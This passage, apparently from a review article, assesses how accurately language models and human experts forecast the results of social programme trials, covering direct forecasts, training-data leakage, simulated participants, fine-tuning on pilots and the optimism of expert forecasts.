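| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.0233 | 0.42 | 0.0176 | 0.31 |
| Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.0226 | 0.44 | 0.0180 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.0299 | 0.25 | 0.0244 | 0.04 |
| Mean of the other papers | – | 0.0348 | 0.13 | 0.0254 | 0.00 |
| Zero forecast | – | 0.0400 | 0 | 0.0255 | 0 |

With each paper weighted equally, Astra's skill is 1 − 0.0213/0.0400, or 0.47. Astra also beat the harder baseline, which predicts the average effect in the other papers, by 39%. Its median absolute error was 0.053 SD, versus 0.082 for that baseline, and its mean absolute error was 0.098 SD, versus 0.122. Some of this error comes from chance variation in the trials' results.

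Whether an error of 0.053 SD is small depends on the programme. If jobseekers' yearly earnings have a standard deviation of $15,000, the error is about $800. The retraining courses in the Anthropic review raised earnings by about $1,000 a year. If Astra were as accurate on retraining as on this sample, half of its forecasts would miss by about $800 or more, which is most of that effect. Astra could still help an official distinguish a course that adds $1,000 from one like Year Up, which added $8,000.

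Astra's skill falls to 0.36 when every question counts equally, and GPT-5.1 is then barely better than predicting zero. An experiment with newspaper subscriptions during Brazil's 2022 elections supplied 319 of the questions and the nursing home study supplied 275, together 69% of the total. The 0.36 therefore mostly reflects how well Astra forecast these two papers. They have less than a tenth of the weight when papers count equally, which makes the 0.47 a better guide to how well Astra would forecast a new study.

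The forecasts were also close to the right size on average, exaggerating differences only slightly. Lines fitted through forecasts and results had slopes of 0.86 for Opus 4.8 and Astra and 0.90 for Fable 5. With a slope of 0.86, two programmes forecast to differ by 0.10 SD differed by 0.086 SD on average. Each question counts equally in these slopes, so the Brazilian and nursing home studies have a large influence on them too.

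### What the intervals add

Vivalt also asked for the 10th and 90th percentiles, which give an 80% interval. For five of the models, these intervals contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the results. GPT-5.1's intervals contained only 65.3%, and it was the only model whose coverage differed detectably from 80%. There were between 21 and 36 papers per model, so a moderate shortfall could go undetected.

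Wider intervals generally came with larger errors, so an interval's width gives users a sign of how far to trust the forecast. Repeating the prompt does not provide the same information, because a model can miss by a wide margin and still give nearly the same answer again. When Vivalt ran identical prompts twice, Astra's forecasts moved by only 0.011 SD on average, about a ninth of its mean error.

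Asking several models may not help much either. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), which covers randomized tests of web pages, reports that 16 votes from a panel of language models contained about as much information as two independent votes. The studied model's confidence did not track whether it was right until the researchers added a procedure for skipping tests it was likely to get wrong. When it answered half of the tests, its agreement with the results reached 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Forecasts of other kinds of trial may therefore have less informative intervals than those in Vivalt's study.

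The intervals can also change which programmes look most promising. Suppose a model gives programme A a mean forecast of 0.10 SD and a 90th percentile of 0.15, and programme B a mean of 0.06 and a 90th percentile of 0.30. A funder who must roll out one of them now would choose A, but one who can run a pilot first, and drop the programme if it fails, might prefer B. Vivalt ranked all the questions both ways and found that choosing the top tenth by the 90th percentile would have replaced between 21.2% and 39.6% of the questions chosen by the mean, depending on the model.

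She did not test which ranking found the better programmes, and the comparison treats every outcome as equally valuable and every programme as equally expensive. A funder who ranked programmes by the 90th percentile would also tend to pick small trials. The intervals are for the trial's reported result, so a small trial has a high 90th percentile partly because its estimate will be noisy.

### How much depends on a few papers

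A few badly forecast papers account for much of the total MSE. To test the influence of individual papers, Vivalt recalculated the MSE leaving out one paper at a time. Astra's MSE stayed between 0.018 and 0.022, so its low error does not depend on any single paper.

Skill is less stable, because it also depends on how large the effects are. Four of the 36 papers in the full sample, with 73 questions between them, came out in January 2026. Without these four, GPT-5.5's MSE barely changes, from 0.0323 to 0.0328, but the zero forecast's falls from 0.0856 to 0.0541, so GPT-5.5's skill drops from 0.62 to 0.39. The averages imply that the mean squared effect in the four papers was about 0.34, equivalent to effects of nearly 0.6 SD, which is very large for a social programme. GPT-5.5's MSE on them was only about 0.03. One of the four papers reports "massive" learning gains from an experiment with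 Khan Academy's learning software in Indian schools.

GPT-5.5 correctly forecast that large effects would be large. But since four papers can change its measured skill this much, another year's trials could produce quite a different figure. The ranking of the models is also uncertain. Vivalt notes that more capable models tended to do better, but the only large gap is between GPT-5.1 and the rest. On the newest papers, Opus 4.6 matched Opus 4.8 and slightly beat Fable 5.

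### Could the models have seen the answers?

The four January papers came out only weeks after GPT-5.5's cutoff, so their results could have leaked into its training data. Leakage is a less likely explanation for its success, though, because GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was more than a year earlier, in September 2024, had an MSE of about 0.04 on the same papers. On the newest papers, Opus 4.6's MSE is only 6% higher than Astra's, even though Opus 4.6's training data ends in August 2025, some nine months before the first of them appeared. Leaked results from the last few months before Astra's cutoff can therefore explain little of its accuracy, unless Astra is worse at forecasting in general than Opus 4.6. Findings that circulated before August 2025 could still have helped both models.

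Vivalt relies mainly on her screening, which excluded any paper with a suspected early disclosure of even one outcome. She also asked the models to report any results they recalled. They reported none for the 39 papers, but some for papers she had excluded because of earlier disclosures. Their answers therefore have some value, though a model could have absorbed a result without being able to recall it.

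She also argues that a few leaks would barely change the average error, because badly forecast papers contribute most of it and a leaked paper would be forecast well. This argument fails for papers with surprising results, because a leak reduces the error most when the forecast would otherwise have been far off.

Some plans included pilot findings, which make forecasting much easier than knowing only the design. The plan for the nursing home study, for example, included findings from a July 2024 pilot, with racial differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points on three measures of how the homes responded. But Astra's skill was no lower when Vivalt removed every study with pilot findings in its plan. On the remaining 18 papers and 251 questions, Astra's MSE was 0.023, against 0.044 for the zero forecast, which gives a skill of about 0.48.

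Some plans were also recent. A trial of the AI tutor Khanmigo was registered in April 2024, but the plan given to the models is dated May 2026 and contained data on how much students had used the tutor. Vivalt removed the results tables and usage figures, and only two questions came from this trial. According to the plan, the researchers set the order of their analyses before running them.

Results could also have leaked through Astra's edits to the questions. Astra's cutoff is later than the release of some papers that the older models had to forecast, so its training data may have included those results. The questions ask for a number without giving one, which limits what the edits could have revealed.

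### Knowing the programme or knowing the outcome

A forecaster can also be accurate without knowing much about the programme. If information campaigns rarely change political attitudes, a model can forecast a small effect for any campaign and usually be close. The model would score well across many kinds of trial, but its forecasts would not help an official choose between two campaigns.

*Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) measured this problem in medicine. Claude Sonnet 5 forecast 878 differences between treatment and comparison groups, from 655 registered trials. It forecast each one twice, once from the full protocol and once with everything that identified the treatment removed. The second version still described the disease, the patients, the outcome and the type of comparison group.

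When the model was given the full protocol, its squared error was 57% lower than that of a baseline that predicted the average effect of earlier trials. When the treatment was left out of the protocol, the model's error was still 46% lower, so most of its advantage over the baseline came from the rest of the protocol. Including the treatment cut the model's error by about 20%, from 54% of the baseline's error to 43%.

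The 20% is probably an underestimate, because the remaining text often reveals the treatment. A language model could name the class of drug from that text 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. The forecasts also responded sensibly to the treatment, changing sign in 86% of cases when Koyun swapped the two groups.

Leakage is a greater concern here than in Vivalt's study. The medical results had been public since as early as 2023, so Claude Sonnet 5 may have been trained on some of them. Koyun could rule this out only for an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, on 217 comparisons from trials completed after the model's training cutoff. Giving that model the treatment information reduced its error by 1% (95% interval −10% to 12%), an estimate too imprecise to show whether the information helped.

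Nobody has run this test on Vivalt's sample. The models' forecasts beat her baseline, the average effects in other papers, so they reflect more than the typical size of effects. But they could have beaten it just by reflecting which outcomes are hard to change. Repeating her forecasts with the programme removed from the documents would show how much their accuracy depends on information about the programme.

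### Asking without a protocol

The studies in the sample may also have been unusually easy to forecast. Vivalt favoured registrations with detailed descriptions, and found that longer documents tended to have smaller forecast errors, though the strength of the link varied between models and types of registration. She sees this as encouraging, since researchers could get better forecasts by describing their studies more fully. But she accepts that studies with long plans may differ in other ways. A well-funded team, for example, might write a longer plan and run a larger trial with less chance error. Asking the models to forecast again from shortened versions of the same plans would distinguish between these explanations.

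An official who asks a chatbot for advice usually has no protocol. "Should we pay for job coaching?" does not specify how many sessions people would get, who would be eligible or when anyone would measure their earnings. The model has to fill in these details and may get them wrong, even if it would forecast a fully described programme well. Vivalt's error figures do not cover such questions.

Nine tenths of the questions are also missing, and researchers may have left out outcomes that hardly changed. If they did, the zero forecast would have done better on the missing questions than on the remaining ones, and the models' advantage across all the questions would be smaller. Vivalt limits her conclusions to outcomes that researchers reported and that she could match. She also notes that selective reporting may be less of a problem in randomized trials, which make up most of her sample.

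Officials who already run a programme can estimate its effect from participants' records instead of asking a model for a forecast. Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, used US income tax records to predict what people in job training would have earned without it, then compared this with what they did earn. They checked their estimates against 37 randomized trials and found errors about as large as those of the trials themselves. This work is much more relevant to retraining than anything in Vivalt's sample. But the method can only be used once people have gone through the programme and had time to earn something afterwards, whereas a direct forecast is available before anyone enrols.

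Vivalt collected no human forecasts on the same questions. She argues that decision-makers often have no trial to rely on, so a model's forecast only has to improve on the judgment they would otherwise use. She also notes that models have done better than people at forecasting geopolitical events, but this does not establish that Astra would forecast more accurately than a labour economist who had read the same 21 plans.

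*Can Large Language Models Help Predict Results From a Complex Behavioural Science Study?* reports a smaller comparison of this kind, in which GPT-4 and 119 human experts forecast the results of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the measured effects was 0.89 for GPT-4's forecasts, 0.87 for the experts' combined forecasts, and 0.07 for those of GPT-3.5, the older model. These correlations do not show whether GPT-4 or the experts predicted the size of the effects accurately, and a single experiment is weak evidence of how they would compare on another.

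## Predictions from simulated participants

Instead of asking a model how large an effect will be, researchers can have it answer as each person in the trial and work out the effect from the answers. To test a message about a carbon tax, for example, they give the model a profile of one person, the text of the message and the survey question. Then they ask again with the control text in place of the message. After doing this for several hundred profiles, they subtract the average control answer from the average treated answer:

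simulated effect = (1/n) Σ [mᵢ(1) − mᵢ(0)]

Here *n* is the number of profiles, and *m*ᵢ(1) and *m*ᵢ(0) are the model's answers for profile *i* with and without the message. Unlike a real person, who can be in only one arm of a trial, each profile can be in both, so the two simulated arms match perfectly. Extra profiles are easy to add and make the estimate more precise. But this is an estimate of the model's response to the message, and *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) points out that it will generally be a biased estimate of the human response.

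### Realistic answers and accurate effects

The bias is the model's average error in the treated arm minus its average error in the control arm. Suppose 40% of people would support the tax without the message and 45% with it. A model that predicts 60% and 65% is wrong by 20 points in both arms but gets the 5-point effect right. If it instead predicts 41% and 44%, it is wrong by only 1 point in each arm, but its estimate of the effect is 3 points, which is two fifths too small.

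Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found a similar gap when they had three small, older models simulate 59,508 participants in 62 countries from an experiment that tested 11 ways of changing climate beliefs, support for climate policy and behaviour. The models predicted individual people's answers about as accurately as two simple regressions did. But their estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with about 4 for the regressions.

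A researcher with no trial results might choose the prompt that best reproduces how people answer without treatment. Li and Ji tried this using the control group. The best-matching prompt, which included examples from similar respondents, made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, it raised the error on behaviour from 8 points to 44.

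Converting effects to standard deviation (SD) units can introduce another error, because simulated participants' answers tend to vary less than people's. If a message raises support by 2 points and people's answers have an SD of 20, the effect is 0.10 SD. If the simulated answers also rise by 2 points but have an SD of only 4, dividing by that SD gives an effect of 0.50 SD.

In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash simulate the participants in 15 social science experiments. The models got the direction of the effects right about 80% of the time. But on the 25 effects whose size could be compared, their average errors ranged from 1.25 to 3.9 standard deviations, many times the effect of most social programmes. In one experiment, all three models produced conditions in which every simulated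 participant gave the same answer. Dividing the simulated effects by the spread of human answers, which an earlier survey might supply, would remove the part of the error caused by this lack of variation.

### Seventy survey experiments

*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (*Nature*, 2026) is the main evidence that the method can work. Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate the participants' answers and compared the resulting effects with the real ones. The simulated and real effects were strongly correlated, and GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. This is a demanding comparison because averaging many people's forecasts cancels some of their individual errors.

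Leakage probably doesn't explain the result. The correlation remained high for studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, and leading open models also did well.

GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of effects. Its estimates were around twice the real effects, according to Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology who wrote about the study. He also reports that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, which implies that the two made partly different mistakes.

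Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, large experiments that each test many interventions on the same outcome. The correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. One possible reason is that knowing which outcomes are easy to change doesn't help with ranking interventions that all target the same one, as an official must do when choosing between ten reminder letters.

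The reanalysis by Shao and colleagues described earlier used this archive. For the 156 comparisons on which the original researchers had a hypothesis, the correlation was 0.81. At a margin of 0.20 SD, GPT-4 passed on 58 of these comparisons, but the zero forecast also passed on 42 of those 58. Shao and colleagues then calculated that a simulation that ignored the treatment, but had as much random noise as GPT-4, would have passed on about 61, slightly more than GPT-4. The total number of passes is therefore no evidence that GPT-4 could predict effects.

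The remaining 16 passes are much better evidence. They came from comparisons that the zero forecast failed, and a simulation that ignored the treatment would have passed only 1.58 such comparisons on average. GPT-4 must therefore have responded to something about the treatments. Still, it passed fewer than one in five of the 84 comparisons that the zero forecast failed and a sufficiently precise simulation could have passed. Rescaling its predictions to correct the exaggeration raised the number of passes to only 22, so some of the misses must have had other causes, including chance error.

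### A message that moved people more than the model

GPT-4 is now an old model, so Shao and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on two experiments about climate norms. One involved 4,003 Americans and tested a message saying that 79% of the public want their fellow citizens to act against global warming. The researchers gave Sonnet the answers each respondent had given before the message, then had it answer the later questions both with and without the message.

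The message hardly changed people's intention to speak up about the climate. The human effect was 0.007 SD and the effect simulated with Sonnet was 0.028 SD, which counts as a match because they differ by less than 0.10 SD. But the zero forecast also passed this test, as did two open models whose effects had the wrong sign.

People's beliefs about other Americans are more informative, because the message did change them. These beliefs moved in the same direction in people and in Sonnet's answers, but by 0.351 SD in people and 0.065 SD in Sonnet's answers, less than a fifth as much. Sonnet closely reproduced the tendency of respondents who had most underestimated support for climate action to change their beliefs the most. Since Shao and colleagues chose to emphasize this outcome after seeing the results, it may be an unusually bad case. Still, the gap is far too large to be due to chance,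 and all five models that answered these questions produced smaller effects than the human one.

GPT-4's simulated effects were typically about double the measured ones, whereas Sonnet's was about a fifth of the measured effect. A researcher who halved every simulated effect based on GPT-4's record would have made Sonnet's forecast worse. Rescaling works only if the new model and experiment produce the same kind of error as the old ones.

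### Simulating groups

Committees make many decisions, and a mistake in simulating one member can affect what all the others write. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated three foreign-policy experiments, first published in 2022, in which people decided alone, as a group of equals, or as a leader with advisers. One tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved. Another tested whether deaths in a military incident make people more likely to suspect hostile intent, and the third tested whether people think less of a proposal when an adversary wrote it. GPT-4o played every group member, and the members exchanged messages over several rounds. Simulating all 771 groups would cost about $980, far less than recruiting over 3,000 people.

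In five of the six group comparisons, the simulated and human effects had the same direction. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because coin tosses would match at least five of the six directions about 11% of the time. The human results were also public before GPT-4o's training cutoff, so the model may have been trained on them. Only four comparisons matched when Zhu and colleagues also took statistical significance into account, and in three the simulated effect differed detectably in size from the human one. The simulation reproduced none of the differences between kinds of respondent in the human data.

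In one of the failures, deaths made human groups of equals more suspicious of the adversary but had no detectable effect on the simulated groups. A plausible explanation is that the scenario's cautious phrase "without further information" influenced the model more than the deaths did. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined, the simulated members kept returning to this phrase and recommended gathering intelligence.

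Zhu and colleagues suggest using such simulations to choose which treatments to test on people. Once researchers have human data, the simulations add very little. In the individual experiments, using a quarter of the human sample gave an average error of about 0.086, and adding GPT-4o's predictions reduced it to 0.085. When the human sample overrepresented certain kinds of people, adding the predictions increased the average error.

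Simulated groups can also be too good at a task for a programme to help them much. Shao and colleagues studied an experiment in which five people discussed a decision, each knowing facts that the others did not. An AI facilitator raised the number of facts mentioned by 2.9 out of 30. When Sonnet 5.5 played all five members, groups without a facilitator already mentioned 27.2 facts on average, so the facilitator could add at most 2.8, and it added 1.0. For the same reason, a simulation of job coaching might show no benefit if the simulated jobseekers already sent every application on time.

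### Two vaccination trials

Most of these experiments measured what people said, but Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, tried to forecast behavior. They used two completed trials of ways to encourage COVID-19 vaccination, both of which checked vaccinations against official records. The Swedish trial assigned 8,286 adults to a control group or one of five treatments, including a payment of 200 kronor (about $24) for getting vaccinated. The Ghanaian trial showed people in 234 villages one of four short videos: a placebo, a health message, or an offer of about $3 or $10 for getting vaccinated.

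Batistoni and colleagues set aside 20% of each trial as a pilot and tested the forecasts on a separate 60%. In that 60%, the Swedish payment raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. In Ghana, the $3 offer raised it by 13.3 points and the $10 offer by 11.2 points, although the $10 estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

Four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters made forecasts under four training protocols: as released, after fine-tuning (further training) on other vaccination studies, after fine-tuning on the pilot, and after fine-tuning on both in turn. The other vaccination studies were eight experiments and six surveys with 87,680 records in total. The researchers used GPT-4o only as released. The table gives each protocol's forecasts for the Swedish payment and the root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of the MSE) across all the effects in each trial. Figures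 are in percentage points, and ranges are across the four open models.

| Forecast | Swedish payment (actual effect 4.7) | RMSE, Sweden | RMSE, Ghana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models as released | 0.2 to 8.4 | 2.3 to 24.7 | 2.0 to 44.5 |
| GPT-4o as released | 4.2 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Tuned on other studies | −5.0 to 45.1 | 8.0 to 19.1 | 1.1 to 22.1 |
| Tuned on the pilot | 1.6 to 2.8 | 2.3 to 3.0 | 6.1 to 13.3 |
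| Tuned on other studies, then the pilot | 0.9 to 4.1 | 1.3 to 3.3 | 3.8 to 8.3 |
| The pilot's own estimates | 2.6 | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| Zero forecast | 0 | 2.3 | 10.2 |

Without the pilot, the models were unreliable, missing vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points. After training on the other studies, the four models estimated the effect of the same Swedish payment at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. One of the released models had a low error in Sweden, but only because it predicted essentially no effect, with about 2% of people getting vaccinated whatever the treatment.

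GPT-4o's forecast of 4.2 points for the payment was close to the 4.7 points in the part of the trial used for testing, but closer to the estimate in the published paper, which may have been in GPT-4o's training data. In Ghana, GPT-4o predicted that offering people $3 would lower vaccination by 5.5 points. Qwen3 32B had the lowest errors there, but its training data may also have included the published results.

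Training the models on the pilot brought most of their predicted vaccination rates close to the real ones, but the models also reproduced the pilot's errors. In Sweden, the pilot had by chance underestimated the effect of the payment, at 1.6 points before adjustment for people's characteristics, and the models trained on it predicted between 1.6 and 2.8. In Ghana, the pilot had only ten or eleven villages in each arm and made the $10 offer appear to lower vaccination by 6.9 points. The models mainly learned which of the named villages had high vaccination rates. This didn't help much in forecasting other villages, so the effects they predicted there tended to shrink towards zero, which often improved the forecasts because the pilot was so misleading.

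The results are also too noisy to show whether the models trained on the pilot did better or worse than the zero forecast. Even a forecaster who knew the true effects could have an RMSE of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana because of chance error in the trial results. The evidence that the models copied the pilot comes from how their forecasts followed its errors across all eight effects. A comparison with simple regressions fitted to the same training data also supports this. In 72 comparisons, covering effects, vaccination rates and individual predictions, the language model was more accurate than the regressions once and less accurate 26 times.

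None of these models was at the frontier in 2026. The GPT-4o version dates from May 2024, and the others were small enough to fine-tune cheaply. The study is therefore good evidence about methods researchers can afford, but much weaker evidence about what GPT-6 Astra could do with the same pilot.

### Adding simulated answers to real ones

Even biased simulations can make a real trial's estimate more precise if they help predict participants' outcomes. Researchers can adjust for the model's prediction for each participant, just as they would for age or other information collected before the trial. According to *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, this adjustment multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes within each arm. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the variance by 25%, the same reduction as adding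 a third more participants.

Correlations for individuals are often much lower than that. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested "digital twins", models that are given detailed personal information about a real person and answer on that person's behalf. The twins' answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with the real people's answers, which would reduce the variance by only 4%.

In Sweden, the gain was equivalent to having up to 15% more participants, because the questionnaire had asked about attitudes to vaccines. A regression on the same four attitude questions did about as well. In Ghana, Batistoni and colleagues found no gain distinguishable from zero. They calculate that measuring the same number of people across more villages would have reduced the standard error by 31% to 41% without a language model.

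### Training on past experiments

Fine-tuning can work much better when the new experiment resembles the old ones. Ye and colleagues trained a model called Chiron partly on 63 past social science experiments. Published papers usually give only averages and spreads, so the researchers created virtual respondents whose answers matched those figures and trained Chiron to reproduce the full range of answers. This addressed the problem of simulated participants being too alike.

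On the 15 experiments held back for testing, Chiron's average error was 0.22 SD, compared with at least 1.25 SD for the three leading models. It got the direction right for 90% of the effects. It also correctly identified 14 cases in which a treatment had no detectable effect, while the models without this training identified only two to five. An error of 0.22 SD is still large for social policy. In the Inter-American Development Bank's review, the average effect of retraining on wages was 0.08 SD.

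In all 78 experiments, people read a scenario and answered questions about it, so Chiron could learn from dozens of comparable treatments. The vaccination corpus was much larger, but its 87,680 records came from eight experiments with very few different treatments, so a model could learn from most of them only who gets vaccinated. Only two of the cash incentives came with data on actual behaviour. One had raised vaccination by a single point, and a labelling error made the other appear to lower it. Batistoni and colleagues suggest building collections around effects instead, with each entry describing an intervention, its dose, its setting and what it changed.

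### Why surveys are easier than field trials

In a survey experiment with a written treatment, the model reads the same text as the participants, and the outcome is an answer they give a few minutes later. Neither is true of field trials. Hullman and colleagues point out that researchers can specify the who, what, when and where of a survey fairly precisely, while field experiments depend on circumstances that nobody controls and often nobody observes. Someone who intends to get vaccinated may live too far from a clinic or forget to go. In Ghana, about two thirds of the variation in vaccination was between villages, and nothing in the participants' demographic profiles showed which villages had high rates.

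Simulated participants also seem to act on their beliefs more than real people do. In the climate experiment that Li and Ji studied, the correlation between beliefs and behaviour was 0.11 among real participants, but 0.39 in the simulated answers with the basic prompt and as high as 0.75 with another. When Li and Ji rewrote three of the interventions to reverse their arguments, the simulated effects on beliefs and policy support generally fell, as they should have, but the effects on behaviour did not change consistently. Telling the models that behaviour usually changes less than attitudes did not reliably help. It improved the forecast for one intervention, barely changed it for another and made it much worse for the third.

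Simulation hardly makes sense for some programmes, such as job training. A simulated jobseeker can read an advertisement for a welding course, but cannot learn to weld or impress an employer. Researchers could still ask the model whether a person with a given profile would have a job two years after the course, but the model would then be forecasting trainees' outcomes directly, one person at a time, rather than simulating a participant.

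### What would show that newer models do better

Greater capability alone doesn't seem to be enough for accurate simulation. The three leading models that Ye and colleagues tested had larger errors, in SD units, than the smaller open model they built Chiron from. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the training that turns models into helpful assistants, which tends to make their answers more uniform. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared seven models from the Qwen3.5 family. The largest model and two of the smaller ones differed significantly from people, but the smallest did not.

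Batistoni and colleagues call for researchers to register simulated forecasts before a trial begins, using models whose training data are known. For a fair policy test, the trial would need to measure behaviour and be large enough to separate good forecasts from bad ones. The estimated effect of the Swedish payment had a standard error of about 2 points, which was too imprecise to distinguish a forecast of 3 points from one of 6. The simulation should also have to beat the zero forecast, the pilot's own estimate and a simple regression, since all three are easy to obtain.

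Simulating participants would also have to be more accurate than a direct forecast by the same model. GPT-6 Astra has already made direct forecasts for the newest papers in Vivalt's sample. If researchers also had it simulate the participants in those studies, they could compare the two methods on the same effects and see whether any advantage of simulation in the survey experiments carried over to the field trials.

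## How well experts forecast, alone and beside models

An official who doesn't ask a model for advice will probably ask an economist or a colleague, or rely on their own judgment. To measure how accurate people are, researchers have described studies to them in advance and compared their forecasts with the results.

Many of these forecasts come from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where research teams post surveys about studies in progress. Most surveys take 5 to 20 minutes. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyses the platform's first 100 projects, which attracted 53,298 forecasts between 2020 and 2024. Results were available for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but their average forecast was still quite informative about which effects would be larger.

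In *Predicting Social Science Results*, Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025) assembled a wider collection of 104 papers with more than 41,000 forecasters. They tested whether each result differed significantly from zero and whether it differed significantly from the average forecast. Results differed significantly from the forecast more often than from zero, so many of the average forecasts were inaccurate, but this comparison doesn't show whether they were too high or too low.

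### How large the optimism is

*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) compared 640 behavioural scientists with simple rules on five forecasting tasks. Three of the tasks involved attempts to change everyday behaviour. Practitioners from behavioural science companies forecast the effects of 53 ways to get members of a gym chain to exercise more. Professors and graduate students forecast the effects of 22 text-message campaigns encouraging Walmart customers to get a flu vaccine. A third group forecast the results of trials by two large US "nudge units", teams that try to influence behaviour through small changes such as rewording a letter.

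| Trials | Average forecast | Average effect | MSE, individual scientists | MSE, zero forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym (extra visits a week) | 2.5 | 0.17 | 6.02 | 0.03 |
| Flu vaccine (percentage points) | 4.5 | 2.1 | 64.24 | 4.80 |
| Nudge units (percentage points) | 4.98 | 1.61 | 54.59 | 7.48 |

In all three cases, a forecast of zero effect was much more accurate than the typical scientist's forecast. The gym forecasts were the furthest off. The practitioners expected members to go two or three more times a week, but the average effect was one more visit every six weeks.

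Forecasts this optimistic can lead a team to run a trial that is too small. The number of people a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect it has to detect, so a team that planned for an effect of 4.98 points when the true effect was 1.61 would recruit about a tenth of the people it needed. Such optimism can also affect the choice of policy. Bowen describes a study in which policymakers became less willing to support a carbon tax when they could choose a nudge instead. Telling them how little the nudge would achieve restored some of their support for the tax.

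Rescaling expert forecasts to correct for optimism, like rescaling results from simulated participants, only works when past studies had the same kind of error as the new one. Dividing every expert forecast by three would be about right for the nudge units, but the gym forecast would still be five times too high and the flu forecast would be too low.

Nudges are also an unusually favourable case for the zero forecast because their effects are small. The zero forecast's MSE of 7.48 for the nudge units corresponds to a typical effect of 2.7 percentage points, or about 0.07 SD if 20% of people would have done the same thing without a nudge. The same calculation for the newest papers in Vivalt's sample gives a typical effect of 0.20 SD. Because the zero forecast was much harder to beat on the nudges, GPT-6 Astra isn't necessarily a better forecaster than Bowen's scientists, even though it beat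 the zero forecast on Vivalt's newest papers and they did worse than the zero forecast on nudges.

### Why the average beats almost all of its members

In the gym, flu and nudge-unit comparisons, Bowen scored each scientist separately. An average of many people's forecasts can be far more accurate than most of the individual forecasts. DellaVigna and Pope demonstrated this in *Predicting Experimental Results* (2016), using an experiment in which nearly 10,000 online workers spent ten minutes alternately pressing two keys. They split the workers between 18 treatments, which used different payments or other motivators, such as comparisons with other workers. They showed 208 academic experts the results of three treatments and asked them to forecast the scores in the other 15.

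The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was off by 5% of the average score. Individual experts were off by 8% on average, and the average forecast was more accurate than 96% of them.

Suppose, for example, that three training courses each raise employment by 2 percentage points, and each of three advisers is right about two courses but badly overestimates the third.

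| Forecaster | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 2 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Adviser B | 2 | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| Adviser C | 8 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Average of the three | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

On each course, two of the advisers are exactly right and the average is 2 points too high. But every adviser makes one large error, which averaging reduces. Over the three courses, the average has a third of each adviser's MSE. DellaVigna and Pope saw a similar pattern. Most experts beat the average forecast on some treatments, but hardly any beat it on all 15 combined.

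For any set of forecasts of the same effect,

average squared error of the members = squared error of their average + variance of their forecasts

In the example, 12 = 4 + 8. The variance is never negative, so the squared error of the average can't be higher than the members' average squared error, and the more the members disagree, the more averaging helps. Most of the benefit comes from the first few people. If the three advisers represented a large population, averaging *n* of them picked at random would give an expected MSE of 4 + 8/*n*, which is 12 for one adviser, 5.6 for five and close to 4 for a hundred. DellaVigna and Pope likewise found that averaging five experts improved accuracy a lot.

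No number of extra advisers would bring the MSE below 4, because averaging cannot remove an error that the whole group shares. In Bowen's figures, the gym practitioners overestimated the effects by 2.32 visits a week on average. The square of that is 5.4, out of an MSE of 6.02, so averaging their forecasts could have removed only about a tenth of the error. For the flu messages, the shared overestimate accounts for just 5.8 of an MSE of 64.24, so averaging might have removed most of the error. But 5.8 is still higher than the zero forecast's MSE of 4.80, and for the nudge units the equivalent figures are 11.4 and 7.48. On these estimates, even the scientists' average forecast would have been less accurate than the zero forecast in all three cases.

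The result is different for the key-pressing experiment, another of Bowen's five tasks. The simple rule was to draw straight lines between the three results the economists had seen, as if workers cared only about pay per point. Its MSE was 49,865, almost the same as the individual economists' 49,884. Averaging reduces the MSE by the variance of the forecasts, so the economists' average would have beaten this rule if their forecasts had a standard deviation of more than about 4 points. They surely disagreed by more than that, since workers typically scored around 2,000. A second rule, which assumed that people would work as hard for a charity as for themselves, had an MSE of 34,639. It may have beaten the average too, but Bowen's figures aren't enough to tell.

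### Which experts to ask

The usual signs of expertise are little help to an official who can consult only a few people and must choose among them. On the prediction platform, academics were only slightly more accurate than other forecasters, according to DellaVigna and Vivalt, and expertise in the study's field made no difference. In the key-pressing experiment, experts who had written about a treatment's topic forecast its results no better than the other experts did. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and PhD students did at least as well as the academic experts. The experts had expected the most cited among them to do best.

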